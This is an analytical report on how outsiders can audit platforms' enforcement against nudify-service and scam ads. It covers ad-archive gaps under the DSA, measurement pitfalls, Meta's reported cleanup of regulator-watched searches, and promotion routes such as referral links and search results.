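Article 39(3) of the DSA makes these errors hard to find because it requires platforms to leave a removed ad's content, and the names of its advertiser and payer, out of the archive. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), platforms have to include part of a "statement of reasons" instead, which is the explanation they must give people whose content they restrict. That part covers the action taken, the facts behind it, any use of automated tools, and the law or rule that the content broke. A notice that names only a policy leaves out most of this required information.

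The rule is meant to keep the archive from spreading illegal images after the ads are removed. But it also stops outsiders from checking whether the notice is right, unless somebody saw or saved the ad before its removal.

*The EU Digital Services Act* criticizes the paragraph for treating all removed ads alike. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius would hide material that is illegal in any context, such as child abuse imagery, but leave visible ads that are harmful only in some circumstances, such as disinformation. Nudify ads don't fit neatly into either group, because an ad with a slogan and a drawing could stay visible without harming anyone, but an ad with a real woman's altered photo would harm her.

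Because the names are deleted from removed ads, a search for a payer finds only the ads that the platform has not removed. If Meta removed every ad that a reseller had paid for, a search for the reseller would find nothing, as if it had never advertised. Keyword searches have the same bias, so a removal rate based on them alone will be too low. Indicator limits the walkthrough of its method to paying members, so other readers can't judge how much this bias affects its 85.7% figure.

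The paragraph does not cover the rest of the entry, so the dates when the ad ran, its targeting and its reach should stay. Outsiders should then be able to calculate how many people saw the ads a platform later removed, even without knowing what those ads contained.

### Removed during the run or afterwards

An ad may carry a removal notice even if it ran for two weeks and spent its full budget. The Tech Transparency Project could not tell whether Meta had deleted GatherOne's ads during or after their scheduled run. If Meta deleted them afterward, the removal did not stop anyone from seeing them, though it may have counted against the advertiser.

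The end date in an ad's archive entry could be the day the platform removed the ad or the day the campaign was due to finish. An outsider can tell which only by checking the ad repeatedly while it runs. The Tech Transparency Project did this with one ad that used a photo of a real child. The group reported the ad on 14 August, its first day, when it had reached four users in the EU. The ad reached another 330 over the following days before Meta removed it.

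A removal rate also depends on when researchers measure it. On 1 September the rate for the 332 ads was 55%. A day later it was 100%, because the researchers had contacted Meta. Reporting only the final figure would credit the platform with removals that the auditors caused. Indicator's phrase "eventually removed" doesn't separate early removals from late ones. A platform that knows which searches outsiders use can also clean up those results first.

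### One removal rate, two kinds of review

The largest gap is the absence of ads that the platform rejects before they run, because the visible removal rate covers only those that got past the first review. Two platforms with very different reviews can have the same rate, as this example with invented numbers shows:

| | Strict review | Lax review |
|---|---|---|
| Nudify ads submitted | 100,000 | 1,100 |
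| Rejected before running | 99,000 | 100 |
| Ran | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removed later | 857 | 857 |
| Never removed | 143 | 143 |
| Visible removal rate | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Share of submitted ads that ran | 1% | 91% |

Outsiders would see identical archives. If a is the share of ads that the first review rejects, and r is the share of running ads that the platform removes later, the overall catch rate is

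C = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − r)

C is 1 − 0.01 × 0.143, or 99.9%, for the strict platform and 1 − 0.909 × 0.143, or 87%, for the lax one. The archive gives an estimate of r but no information about a. Even C overstates the lax platform's protection, because it counts an ad as caught even when people had already seen it.

The visible rate can also fall when a platform improves. Suppose 1,000 nudify ads run in one year, 800 easy to recognize and 200 hard. The platform later removes all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, a removal rate of 80%. The next year it gets better at the first review and stops 700 of the easy ads before they run. Now 300 ads run, and the platform removes 100 of them, a rate of 33%. Users see less than a third as many nudify ads, but in the archive the platform appears to have become much worse.

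Wrongful rejections don't appear in Meta's archive either, because it doesn't hold rejected ads. InsideHook reports on a study by the Center for Intimacy Justice, an advocacy group, that compared women's health ads rejected by Facebook and Instagram, on conditions such as endometriosis, with erectile dysfunction ads the platforms had accepted. To make that comparison, the group needed copies of the rejected ads from outside the archive.

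To judge a platform's ad review, an outsider would need to know how often it lets violating ads through and how often it wrongly flags ads. Only platforms can measure these error rates. *ARGUS* (2026) describes software for reviewing ads and a trial of it on a live advertising platform. The engineers sent a small share of incoming ads to the new system and the rest to the old one, and had experts recheck the decisions. The new system cut the rate at which violating ads got through by 35.2% and wrongly flagged 0.32% of ads.

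### Counting both kinds of error

Outsiders have come closest to measuring enforcement error rates for political ads. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) counted the ads Facebook wrongly took down and those it missed in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*. When Facebook noticed an undeclared political ad already running, it took the ad down but left it in the archive with a notice.

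Each day from July 2020 to February 2021, the team tried to copy every active ad from all Pages that had recently run a political ad. It collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 Pages. Fourteen days after an ad first appeared, the team checked whether Facebook had marked it as political. Facebook had marked 72,678 ads that advertisers had not declared as political.

To estimate how many of these decisions were wrong, three of the researchers judged a random sample of 300 marked ads from American advertisers against Facebook's definition. They judged 166 not political and 65 political, and could not agree on the other 69. Applying the 55% error rate to all 72,678 ads gives about 40,191 wrong decisions and 32,487 right ones.

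Finding the misses was harder because nobody could judge 30 million ads one by one. The team listed Pages that clearly belonged to politicians, parties and similar organizations. Facebook's rules counted every ad from such a Page as political, so the team counted any ad that the Page had not declared and Facebook had not marked as a miss, and found 116,963 of them.

Two standard measures summarize the result. Precision is the share of marked ads that really were political:

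32,487 / (32,487 + 40,191) = 0.45

Recall is the share of undeclared political ads that Facebook marked:

32,487 / (32,487 + 116,963) = 0.22

Both figures make Facebook's enforcement look better than it was. The precision calculation counts all 69 disputed ads as correct decisions, and excluding them would lower precision to 65/231, or 0.28. The recall calculation counts missed ads only on obviously political Pages, where Facebook should have caught them most easily. On those Pages alone, Facebook marked 6,010 of 122,973 undeclared ads, or 4.9%.

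The team also found large differences between countries. Facebook missed 0.85% of the ads from self-declared political Pages in the United States, but between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. But these percentages include the ads that advertisers declared themselves. Facebook caught only 3.7% of the ads that American political advertisers failed to declare, no better than its worldwide figure. The low American miss rate is therefore due more to advertisers declaring their ads than to Facebook's detection.

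Daily copying let the team measure how quickly Facebook detected ads, which the archive alone does not show. Of the 72,678 ads that Facebook marked while they were running, it caught 40% within a day, but 5,885 ran for more than a week. It marked another 49,263 only after they had stopped running. These were 40% of all the ads it marked, so a removal rate that ignored timing would have counted as removals many ads that had already ended.

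Pages that repeatedly broke the rules faced few consequences. All 75 Pages with the most marked ads kept advertising. Of the 13,900 Pages with at least one marked ad, 458 (3.3%) were later gone from Facebook, compared with 7.2% of all Pages in the study.

The audit leaves out ads that Facebook stopped before they ran, which is also the archive's main gap. Facebook reported rejecting about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States between March 2020 and election day because the advertisers had not completed its authorization process. That is far more than the number of ads it caught later, which suggests that the first review caught most of the ads Facebook stopped. But an advertiser may have submitted the same ad many times, so the number of different ads behind the 3.3 million is unknown.

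Later research on EU ads has found similar error rates. *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024) studied 16 EU countries and concluded that over 60% of the ads Meta treated as undeclared political ads were not political under its own guidelines. It estimated that Meta acted on only 7.7% of the political ads that advertisers had failed to declare. *No Embargo In Sight* (Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin) put this share below 5%, and also found that Meta's decisions were inconsistent half of the time and that enforcement was weaker in less widely spoken languages. Bouchaud worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

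Meta's later ban on political ads in the EU made its rule on them more like its rule on nudify ads. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* describes 181 ads placed after the ban, of which Meta removed 19 as political. The others avoided party branding and promoted things like surveys and local events, so the ban may have allowed some of them. Carolan (2026), in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, reports research on Cyprus's May 2026 election that found Meta and TikTok had repeatedly sold political ads to candidates and anonymous buyers.

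Researchers could adapt the 2022 method to nudify ads. Known nudify services would replace political parties, because any ad for such a service breaks the rule. The team would copy these advertisers' ads every day and check after 14 days which ones Meta had removed. This would measure recall within 14 days, which is more informative than an eventual removal rate of 85.7%. It would still leave out services that nobody had identified, just as the political audit left out Pages that Facebook had never noticed.

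Precision, the share of removed ads that actually broke the rules, would be harder to measure. Le Pochat and colleagues could judge whether Facebook's decisions were right because Facebook left the ads it had marked in its archive. Article 39(3) requires platforms to delete the content of removed nudify ads, so researchers would have to copy a very large number of ordinary ads in advance to have any chance of finding wrongful removals. Nobody has published an estimate of how many ads for harmless photo editors Meta removes by mistake.

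### Test ads

Researchers can test a platform's initial ad review directly by submitting their own ads, because they know what each ad contains and learn whether the platform accepted it.

Placing test ads can reveal both ads that a platform wrongly prohibits and ads that it wrongly approves. Matias and colleagues, whose work Le Pochat and colleagues summarize, placed ads that a reviewer might mistake for political ones. Facebook wrongly prohibited 10 of 238, or 4.2%, and Google prohibited none. According to Futurism, the Tech Transparency Project used Meta's image generator to make ads that broke several of the company's rules, and aimed them at teenagers. Meta approved most of them in less than five minutes.

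Meta's approval of a harmful test ad shows that the first review failed. It doesn't show that the ad would have kept running, because Meta can review an ad again at any time, and researchers can't leave a harmful ad up to find out. A test ad for a nudify service would also have to lead to a harmless page, so a review that checks the landing page might pass it.

Small tests can't establish a low error rate. If a platform rejects all of 30 test ads, a 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate still extends to about 10%. The result also applies only to the researchers' account, which may be new and have a small budget. A large reseller's ads might go through a different process, which a test from an ordinary account would not show.

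According to the Tech Transparency Project, a Reuters reporter tested ad resellers and found that several smaller Chinese agencies, including one associated with GatherOne, approved ads for obvious financial scams. The test examined the agencies' checks rather than Meta's, and neither an archive nor an ordinary test ad can show that part of the process.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

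The DSA also requires platforms to send the European Commission a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, and the Commission publishes these in its Transparency Database. Platforms publish totals in separate reports. Since the two sources should describe the same decisions, researchers can check them against each other.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did so for eight platforms in the second half of 2025. The platforms had sent 630 million statements. The table compares the decisions that the platforms made on their own initiative under their terms of service:

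| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |

The two sources' figures for YouTube ads agree closely, but their figures for users' content differ by a factor of more than 170. Even for ads, the shares of decisions that involved automated tools differed greatly between the sources. Facebook and Instagram reported using fully automated moderation extensively but did not mark any statement as fully automated.

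Many statements also arrived late, with a typical delay after the decision of about one day for YouTube, 18 days for TikTok and 31 days for X. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found TikTok statements from 2024 with impossible dates, which placed the moderation before the content's publication. These errors are a small share of the total, but a platform could have caught them with a simple check.

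The platforms' reports also include recall figures for their automated moderation. YouTube reported 99.96% for ads and 0.15% for users' content, and Facebook reported 52% across its platform. These figures may not be comparable with the 22% calculated by Le Pochat and colleagues, who looked for ads that had slipped past every check. A platform can only count the violations it knows about, so its calculation may leave out such ads.

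The database could be useful for studying nudify ads because YouTube's 49 million decisions about ads may cover ads that Google refused before they ran. If so, it holds some record of the first review, which the ad archive lacks. But the statements describe these ads only in general terms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that the database leaves out the moderated content and that platforms seldom fill in the optional fields for details. The paper tries to make up for this by using a language model to match statements to the platforms' own rules.

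The database also can't fill the gaps in the archive. Its statements include the date of the platform's decision, and the archive has an ad's dates and reach. Matching the two would show whether a nudify ad came down during its run or afterwards. But Trujillo and colleagues point out that nobody can connect a statement to a particular piece of content, so an outsider who finds a removal notice in the Ad Library can't look up the decision behind it.

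## What happens when platforms know which searches are being watched?

Most counts of nudify ads come from archive searches. These counts are a fair guide to the rest of a platform only if the platform treats the ads those searches find like any others. Internal Meta documents suggest that Meta hasn't always done so. Jeff Horwitz described the documents in a Reuters story on 31 December 2025, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The documents concern scam ads, not nudify ads, but the searches for both ran in the same archive.

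### How Meta cleaned up the results in Japan

In 2024, Japanese regulators were angry about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including bogus investments and celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser, which would have reduced both fraud and Meta's revenue. It began a large enforcement campaign. Its staff had noticed that the regulators were using the Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well Meta was fighting scams.

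Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most often to look for scam ads in the archive. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the archive and from the company's platforms. They called this managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, and wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, the searches found fewer than 100 such ads a week, "hitting 0 for the last 4 days of the sprint".

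A prominent legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. Whether the cleaner search results influenced that decision is unknown, and the ministry responsible declined to comment.

Meta then added the method to what staff called a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. They built a long keyword list for each country, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Meta also made two changes to the archive:

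- Searches now show only active ads unless the user changes the setting, so ads that Meta has already blocked no longer appear by default.
- When a search brings up an ad, Meta's software checks it against the rules again, which gives Meta a second chance to catch ads that passed the first review.

The new default probably matters most in the EU and the UK, where the archive also keeps commercial ads that have ended. Managers also proposed removing keyword search, but Meta decided against it because it feared how regulators would react. A spokesman said that Meta was not considering the idea. Without keyword search, Meta's archive would be about as hard to investigate as Google's, and most of the known nudify ads might never have been found.

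### Is Meta's reply convincing?

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called it "disingenuous" to suggest that the deletions were misleading. He argued that Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the archive, so fewer scam ads in the archive mean fewer on the platforms. Another spokesperson told Blaze Media (*Meta accused of deleting scam ads to dodge government regulation*) that Reuters would not share details of the documents, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months.

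Stone is right that every deleted ad stopped reaching people. Meta also did much more in Japan than clean up search results. In *SNS 等におけるなりすまし型「偽広告」への対応に関するヒアリングシート*, a questionnaire for Japan's communications ministry, Meta reported removing about 5,275,000 scam ads aimed at Japan between 5 March and 1 June 2024. That is about 59,000 a day, while the watched searches eventually found fewer than 100 a week. The periods may not coincide, but the difference is so large that most removals probably had nothing to do with those searches.

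The same comparison weakens Stone's other argument, that fewer ads in the results mean fewer on the platform. That is true, but the drop may be no larger than the number of ads Meta deleted from the results. Regulators who got no results had checked a tiny part of a platform from which Meta had recently been removing tens of thousands of scam ads a day.

Outsiders can't read the quoted passages in context, so they have to rely on Reuters' interpretation. But Stone confirmed that Meta's staff regularly search the archive for scam ads, so the main dispute is about why they do it. A phrase like "not findable" is hard to explain if the only aim was to reduce fraud.

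The fall in user reports is better evidence for Meta's case because it doesn't depend on archive searches. But only Meta can see those reports, and people may stop reporting if nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, according to an earlier story in the Reuters series.

A review by Japan's communications ministry (総務省), *デジタル広告の流通を巡る諸課題への対応に関するモニタリング（令和７年度）結果* (2026), reports that police-recorded cases of investment fraud on social media peaked in April 2024 and then declined, but remained numerous. In about half of them, the victim's first contact with the fraudsters was through a banner or similar ad. The police records are independent of Meta, and the decline fits Meta's account, although other companies were also tightening their checks.

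Recorded cases of investment and romance fraud later rose in at least two of Japan's 47 prefectures. *ＳＮＳ型投資・ロマンス詐欺の現状と対策について*, from the Kanagawa police (神奈川県警察), lists 851 cases in 2025, up from 538. *令和７年中のＳＮＳ型投資・ロマンス詐欺の認知状況等について* (2026), from the Fukuoka police (福岡県警察), reports a rise of about 15% to 761. These figures cover all platforms and include frauds that began without an ad, so they can't show that scam ads on Meta increased. They do show that a few days of empty search results couldn't be used to predict how much fraud would follow.

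Meta could settle some of this by publishing how many ads aimed at Japan it rejects and removes, which it has told the ministry only in confidence.

### No results, but only 3% fewer ads

Suppose 10,000 ads on a platform break its rules, and the regulators' usual searches can find 300 of them. If the platform learns what the searches are and deletes those 300, the regulators' count falls to zero, but the true number falls by only 3%, to 9,700.

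The table compares this platform with one that halves violating ads everywhere. It also includes a second set of searches that the platform doesn't know about, which can find 200 other ads:

| | Found by watched searches | Found by secret searches | All violating ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Platform deletes only what the watched searches find | 0 | 200 | 9,700 |
| Platform halves violating ads everywhere | 150 | 100 | 5,000 |

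Regulators who saw only the watched searches would prefer the first platform, although its users face almost twice as many violating ads.

How misleading the measure becomes depends on how many of the ads the watched searches can find. If the platform deletes everything they return, the true reduction equals the archive's completeness multiplied by the searches' recall. In the example, this is 3%. If the searches could find 6,000 of the 10,000 ads, deleting the results would remove 60% of the ads. Searches may find a larger share of ads for nudify services than for scams, because nudify services have a narrower range of products to describe. But many nudify ads have no revealing text, so a word list can't find them.

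A list also covers only the kinds of ads somebody has thought to look for. In October 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, reported that ads for fake concealed-carry permits had reached millions of people on Meta (*Grandma got her gun*, 2026). A list of celebrity names and investment slogans would probably miss them. Scams in general have also remained visible. In December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads, as Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission*.

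### Verification in Taiwan and Singapore

The documents also include Meta's tests of advertiser verification. Before Taiwan required verification, about 18% of Meta's advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one rule on false advertising or banned products. Unverified advertisers produced twice as much of this advertising as verified ones. Regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that such fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied with the requirement.

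In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry claims a far larger effect, with the rate of investment scam ads falling by 96% and the rate of impersonation ads by 94%. Its figures cover only these scams, over about a year in which Taiwan also scanned ads with its own AI system and opened a portal for reporting them. Meta's figure is therefore a better estimate of the effect of verification alone, although that effect was smaller in some tests.

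Much of the blocked advertising went to other countries. An advertiser on Meta can target several countries in one campaign. If the advertiser can't show ads in Taiwan because it is unverified, Meta's software spends the money on users in the other countries. According to one document from March 2025, the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the harm would move too. Staff concluded that unless Meta required verification everywhere, it would only be moving scams from one country to another.

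Horwitz saw the gap between countries when he bought test ads that promised an unrealistic return on investments. He couldn't run them in Taiwan or Singapore, but they reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, he writes in another of the stories that The Pulitzer Prizes reprinted.

In an example that again uses invented numbers, a scam ad runs in Taiwan, Japan and the United States, and its budget buys 100,000 impressions, 10,000 of them in Taiwan. After Taiwan introduces verification, the same budget buys 100,000 impressions in Japan and the United States. People searching the archive for ads in Taiwan now find one scam ad fewer, while those searching in the other two countries find the same ad as before, because it was already running there. A researcher who counts ads in all three countries will therefore see an improvement in one and no change in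 the others, although the ad gets as many impressions as before.

Impression or reach figures would show the shift, but Meta's archive gives reach for commercial ads only in the EU and the UK. The same money could even buy more views in the countries that receive the extra ads, if it is cheaper to reach people there.

People in Taiwan still see fewer scam ads, and advertisers who target only Taiwan have no other audience to switch to. But the effect on the worldwide total of scam impressions is small. If Taiwan had 1% of that total, a 29% fall there would reduce it by 0.29%. If two thirds of the lost impressions moved to other countries, the reduction would be about 0.1%.

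Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or roughly $7.9 billion at the 2024 level. It considered announcing universal verification in 2025 but dropped the plan, and the documents don't include a reason. Stone says verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of revenue now comes from advertisers Meta considers verified.

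He has a point about nudify ads. The reseller GatherOne belongs to a registered company and would presumably pass an identity check. Verification would make its ads easier to trace, but wouldn't stop them unless Meta acted on what it learned.

### What auditors can do

An auditor can keep her search terms private and change them often, but the platform will still log them because it runs the search engine. Meta also requires users of its API to confirm their identity first. However, Meta's staff in Japan looked for the most popular search terms, which wouldn't include a phrase that one person has used twice.

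Changing the search terms makes trends harder to follow, since a count may rise only because the new words find more ads. To account for this, the auditor can run the old and new lists side by side once before retiring the old one. She can also keep a fixed public list to compare with the private one. In the table above, the public list would drop to zero while the private one stayed at 200, a strong sign that the platform had cleaned up the watched results. With private lists, nobody can check the work until she publishes them. These lists also miss ads that contain no revealing words.

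Random samples are harder to game. If the auditor draws ads from the archive at random, the platform can improve her result only by removing violating ads everywhere. Google's European dataset allows random sampling, although someone must open each ad's page. On Meta she could search for random words, as Silva and colleagues did in Brazil, but this would overrepresent ads with a lot of text.

Random sampling works well for measuring common violations but is nearly useless for rare ones. If 18% of the ads in an archive broke the rules, a random sample of 1,000 would estimate that share to within about 2.4 percentage points. But if one ad in 10,000 were a nudify ad, a sample of that size would have about a 90% chance of containing none. An auditor could sample only ads for photo and AI apps, where the share should be much higher, but she would need keywords or categories to find those ads,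 and she would miss nudify ads disguised as something else.

Someone also has to judge each ad, and the platform may disagree. When Singapore police gave Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff decided that only 23% broke the company's rules. The outright ban on nudify services leaves less room for such disputes.

Dated snapshots protect an audit against changes in the archive. Each should record the search settings as well as the results, because a switch to showing only active ads can lower the count even when the ads haven't changed. Saved results also let the auditor check later which ads have disappeared.

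Snapshots also matter because Meta rechecks the ads that a search brings up, so the auditor's own search may lead Meta to remove some of them. This can distort a capture-recapture estimate. Suppose again that two independent searches of a set of 500 ads would find 200 and 150, with 60 in common. If Meta deletes half of the first 200 before the second search, that search will find only 120 ads, 30 of them from the first set. The estimate becomes 200 × 120 / 30 = 800 instead of 500, even though only 400 ads remain. Running both searches at nearly the same time reduces the error.

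Saving ads takes storage and staff time, and the law may forbid keeping the worst material, such as sexual images of children. Snapshots also can't include ads the platform removed before the first search. If Meta's software finishes its second check before the results appear, the auditor won't see the ads it caught.

Independent samples don't rely on the archive, and the platform doesn't know which ads volunteers will record. Suppose one in 1,000 ad impressions recorded by volunteers shows a violating ad, so that 100,000 recordings contain about 100. That number will fall to about 97 if the platform cleans up only the watched searches, and to about 50 if it halves violating ads everywhere. Chance can move a count of 100 by about 20 either way, so this sample would distinguish the two platforms in the table, whereas ranking them by the watched searches gave the wrong order.

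This check takes the most effort of the four, because nudify ads are so rare that catching them requires a great many volunteers. It also misses ads in phone apps, and platforms can obstruct it, as Facebook did with Ad Observer. The volunteers need to live in several countries, since a panel in Taiwan alone would show the same improvement as Taiwan's part of the archive.

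## Which promotion of AI abuse services never reaches an ad archive?

Ad archives are meant to record what advertisers pay a platform to show. An AI abuse service can also reward strangers for each customer they bring in, or appear on the first page of search results without paying anyone. Even a complete archive would omit both kinds of promotion, but volunteers who record what they see online would come across them.

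*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind AI-made sexual images of people who didn't consent. It sorts these technologies into 11 categories, from training data to payment processors. Four categories help people discover the tools: ad platforms, search engines, app stores and the online communities that make such images. The table divides these routes more finely and adds a few others.

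| How people find a service | Public record |
|---|---|
| Paid ads on social media | Ad archives, with all their gaps |
| Referral links and forum posts | The posts are public until someone deletes them, but nobody publishes the rewards |
| Creators' videos and posts | Archive sections for declared paid posts, which are nearly empty |
| Adult websites | Only for ads, on the few adult sites that the EU classes as very large platforms |
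| Search engines | Only for paid search ads |
| App stores | Only for ads shown in the EU |
| Messaging channels | None, though outsiders can read the public channels |
| Chatbots' answers | None |

### Where the visitors come from

The best figures on how much each route matters come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). The report found 181 websites that could turn photos of real people into sexual images. The ten most visited had an estimated 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026, according to Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic.

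| Source of the visit | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (typed or saved address) | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media, including any ads there | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display ads, such as banners | 4.4 million | 2.7% |
| Email | 10,396 | Under 0.01% |
| Paid search ads | 1,406 | Under 0.001% |

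By these figures, archived ads could account for at most about 10.2 million visits to the largest sites, or 6.3% of the total. That assumes every visit from social media came from an ad, and that the archives held all of those ads and all the display ads. The real share must be lower, because YouTube and X sent more than half of the social media visits and the researchers found plenty of unpaid promotion on both. Many of the display ads also probably ran on sites that keep no archive. Facebook and Instagram, where investigators have found nearly all the known ads, sent 855,000 visits, or 0.5% of the total.

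The share of visits that come from ads can understate the share of customers they bring in. If a man finds a site through an ad, saves the address and returns nine times, the ad accounts for only one of his ten visits, but the site would not have had him as a customer without it. Leaving out direct visits removes much of this effect and raises the ceiling to 13% and the share for Facebook and Instagram to 1.1%.

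The sample may also make ads look less important than they are. The institute found its 181 sites through search engines, so it could easily have missed services that rank low there and depend on ads. It also included face-swap and photo-editing tools that lack safeguards, some of which aren't strictly AI abuse services. That may be why its top ten had about 54 million visits a month, while Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reported just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025.

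### The service that got 90% of its traffic from Meta

The strongest evidence that ads matter is a January 2025 report by 404 Media that one nudify service got 90% of its traffic from Facebook and Instagram. That figure also came from Similarweb, so different measuring tools probably don't explain the gap between 90% and 0.5%.

Part of the explanation is that the 90% covers only three web addresses, which together had about 240,000 visitors. The service advertised these addresses on Meta, and they sent visitors on to the service. An address used this way will get nearly all its visitors from ads, even if the service also finds customers in other ways. The figure shows that the ads worked, but it may overstate how much the whole service depended on them.

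The services that advertise on Meta are mostly small. Indicator found that the most popular ones often rely on adult websites and creators instead. These services also seem to have a steady supply of returning customers, which fits the large share of direct visits in the institute's figures. A new service has no returning customers and no place in the search rankings, so it probably has to pay to attract visitors.

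Ad archives could therefore capture most, perhaps as much as nine tenths, of the promotion of a small service that gets its customers through paid advertising, but a few percent at best for an established website. The share for apps is unknown, because the institute's traffic figures cover only websites.

A fall in archived ads may thus have little to do with how many people use the leading services. Traffic to the ten sites that Indicator tracks rose 4% in the six months to October 2025, although Meta sued one advertiser and announced its new measures during that time.

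### Referral codes on Reddit

Referral links are the closest substitute for ads. A service gives each user a personal link, and the user earns credits or money when somebody follows it and pays. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of promotion on Reddit, a site made up of many discussion forums.

They collected 78,308 posts and comments written between 9 June and 21 November 2025 in six forums for AI-made adult content. They read 400 that contained links to compile a list of 54 commercial nudify apps, then searched the whole collection for those names. They found that 3,683 posts and comments (4.7%) mentioned at least one app, with the share ranging from 2.4% to 41.5% across the forums. When they checked 400 of the matches by hand, only one was wrong.

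Of the 17,386 people who wrote in these forums, 1,543 (8.9%) mentioned an app, and 1,021 of those also posted a referral link. Of the 3,683 posts and comments, 2,456 (two thirds) included such a link and only one mentioned consent.

Most of this promotion came from people who posted a few times and stopped. The average promoter posted referral links 2.4 times, and even the ten most active posted them on fewer than 15 days each. Posting more didn't bring more attention. The ten promoters who posted most averaged 34 posts each and received 21 replies between them, while the ten who drew the most replies averaged three posts and 145 replies each.

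Promoters therefore had good reason to add their links beneath already popular posts. One post from July 2025 collected more than 380 replies with referral links, and new ones were still arriving in November. In other threads, people agreed to click each other's links so both would earn credits. Some accounts replied up to ten times in quick succession, so the researchers suspected they were automated.

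A change at the most frequently mentioned app suggests how much the rewards matter. In October 2025 its operator changed the terms of service to let it end the rewards program and remove credits from users' accounts. Mentions of the app then fell sharply, and most that remained were complaints about lost credits. This is only one case, and the loss of credits may have driven away customers as well as promoters. Some users also moved to other apps.

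The researchers chose forums devoted to adult AI content, so the percentages don't describe Reddit as a whole. Their list of 54 apps may also be incomplete. They counted posts, which doesn't show how many customers the posts brought in. By the institute's figures, Reddit sent the ten largest sites 691,000 visits in three months, or 0.4% of their traffic. Smaller services may depend on Reddit more.

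No ad archive covers referral links, but Reddit posts are public, and Medeiros and colleagues got the posts they studied from an independent copy of the site's data. They suggest that collecting posts this way regularly could uncover new services. That would especially help investigators use Google's ad archive, because they need a name or web address to search it.

Some services pay promoters in money instead of credits. At least 12 of the institute's 181 sites had pages for such affiliates. One service claims to pay affiliates up to 40% of the revenue they bring in, and to have paid out more than $2.6 million so far. If that is true, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. Patane could not verify the claim while researching *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the online research company Graphika.

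### Mass posting and search results

Patane found about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated or fake, that had promoted one nudify service since April 2025. By the end of February 2026, they had posted more than 74,000 times, in variations of the same few messages. The posts from the busiest accounts got almost no response. X's ad archive wouldn't include any of these posts, since nobody paid X to show them. Indicator reported that one popular nudify service pays X for a blue badge, and the archive wouldn't include that fee either.

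Counting posts can give the wrong idea of which platforms matter most. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found almost 290,000 mentions of such tools on X between June 2020 and July 2025, or 70% of the total across the seven platforms it compared. In the institute's later traffic figures, X sent the ten largest sites 1.3 million visits, while YouTube, with far fewer posts, sent 1.8 million.

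Unpaid search results brought far more people to the ten sites than social media did. The sites had more than 28,000 visits from unpaid results for every visit from a paid search ad. An investigator who found no nudify ads in Google's archive could reasonably conclude that Google was keeping them out of its paid results, but would learn nothing about the unpaid results through which most people reach these sites from Google.

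In its 2026 study, the institute found links to nudify tools on the first page of results from Google, Bing and Yahoo. Many led to articles that recommended the "best" ones, some of them on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. Ding and colleagues note that 47 US attorneys general asked search companies in 2025 to steer users away from such material. Nobody publishes a record of past search results, so outsiders can check whether the companies have done so only by repeating the same searches and saving the pages.

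### Images made to order

Some sellers have no website or app to advertise. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users post a photo of someone and ask others to turn it into a sexual image. Over 41 days in early 2026 they identified 16,876 requests, about three quarters of them for images of non-celebrities. Using face matching, they found a response to 22.6% of the requests.

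Medeiros and colleagues found a much lower rate, 0.4%, on another 4chan board with a different purpose, where users mainly discussed how to make such images themselves. Medeiros and colleagues also counted only direct replies to a request, while Cui and colleagues counted any matching image in the same discussion.

On the board for requests, 61 named accounts produced about a fifth of the 24,105 abusive images and videos that Cui and colleagues identified. Some of these accounts gave Discord or Telegram contact details and offered custom images there, typically for a fee. An account that sells such images is an AI abuse service too, and the free images are its advertising. Outsiders could hardly publish a searchable record of these ads, because the ads are abusive images of real people. Cui and colleagues are releasing their software but not the images.

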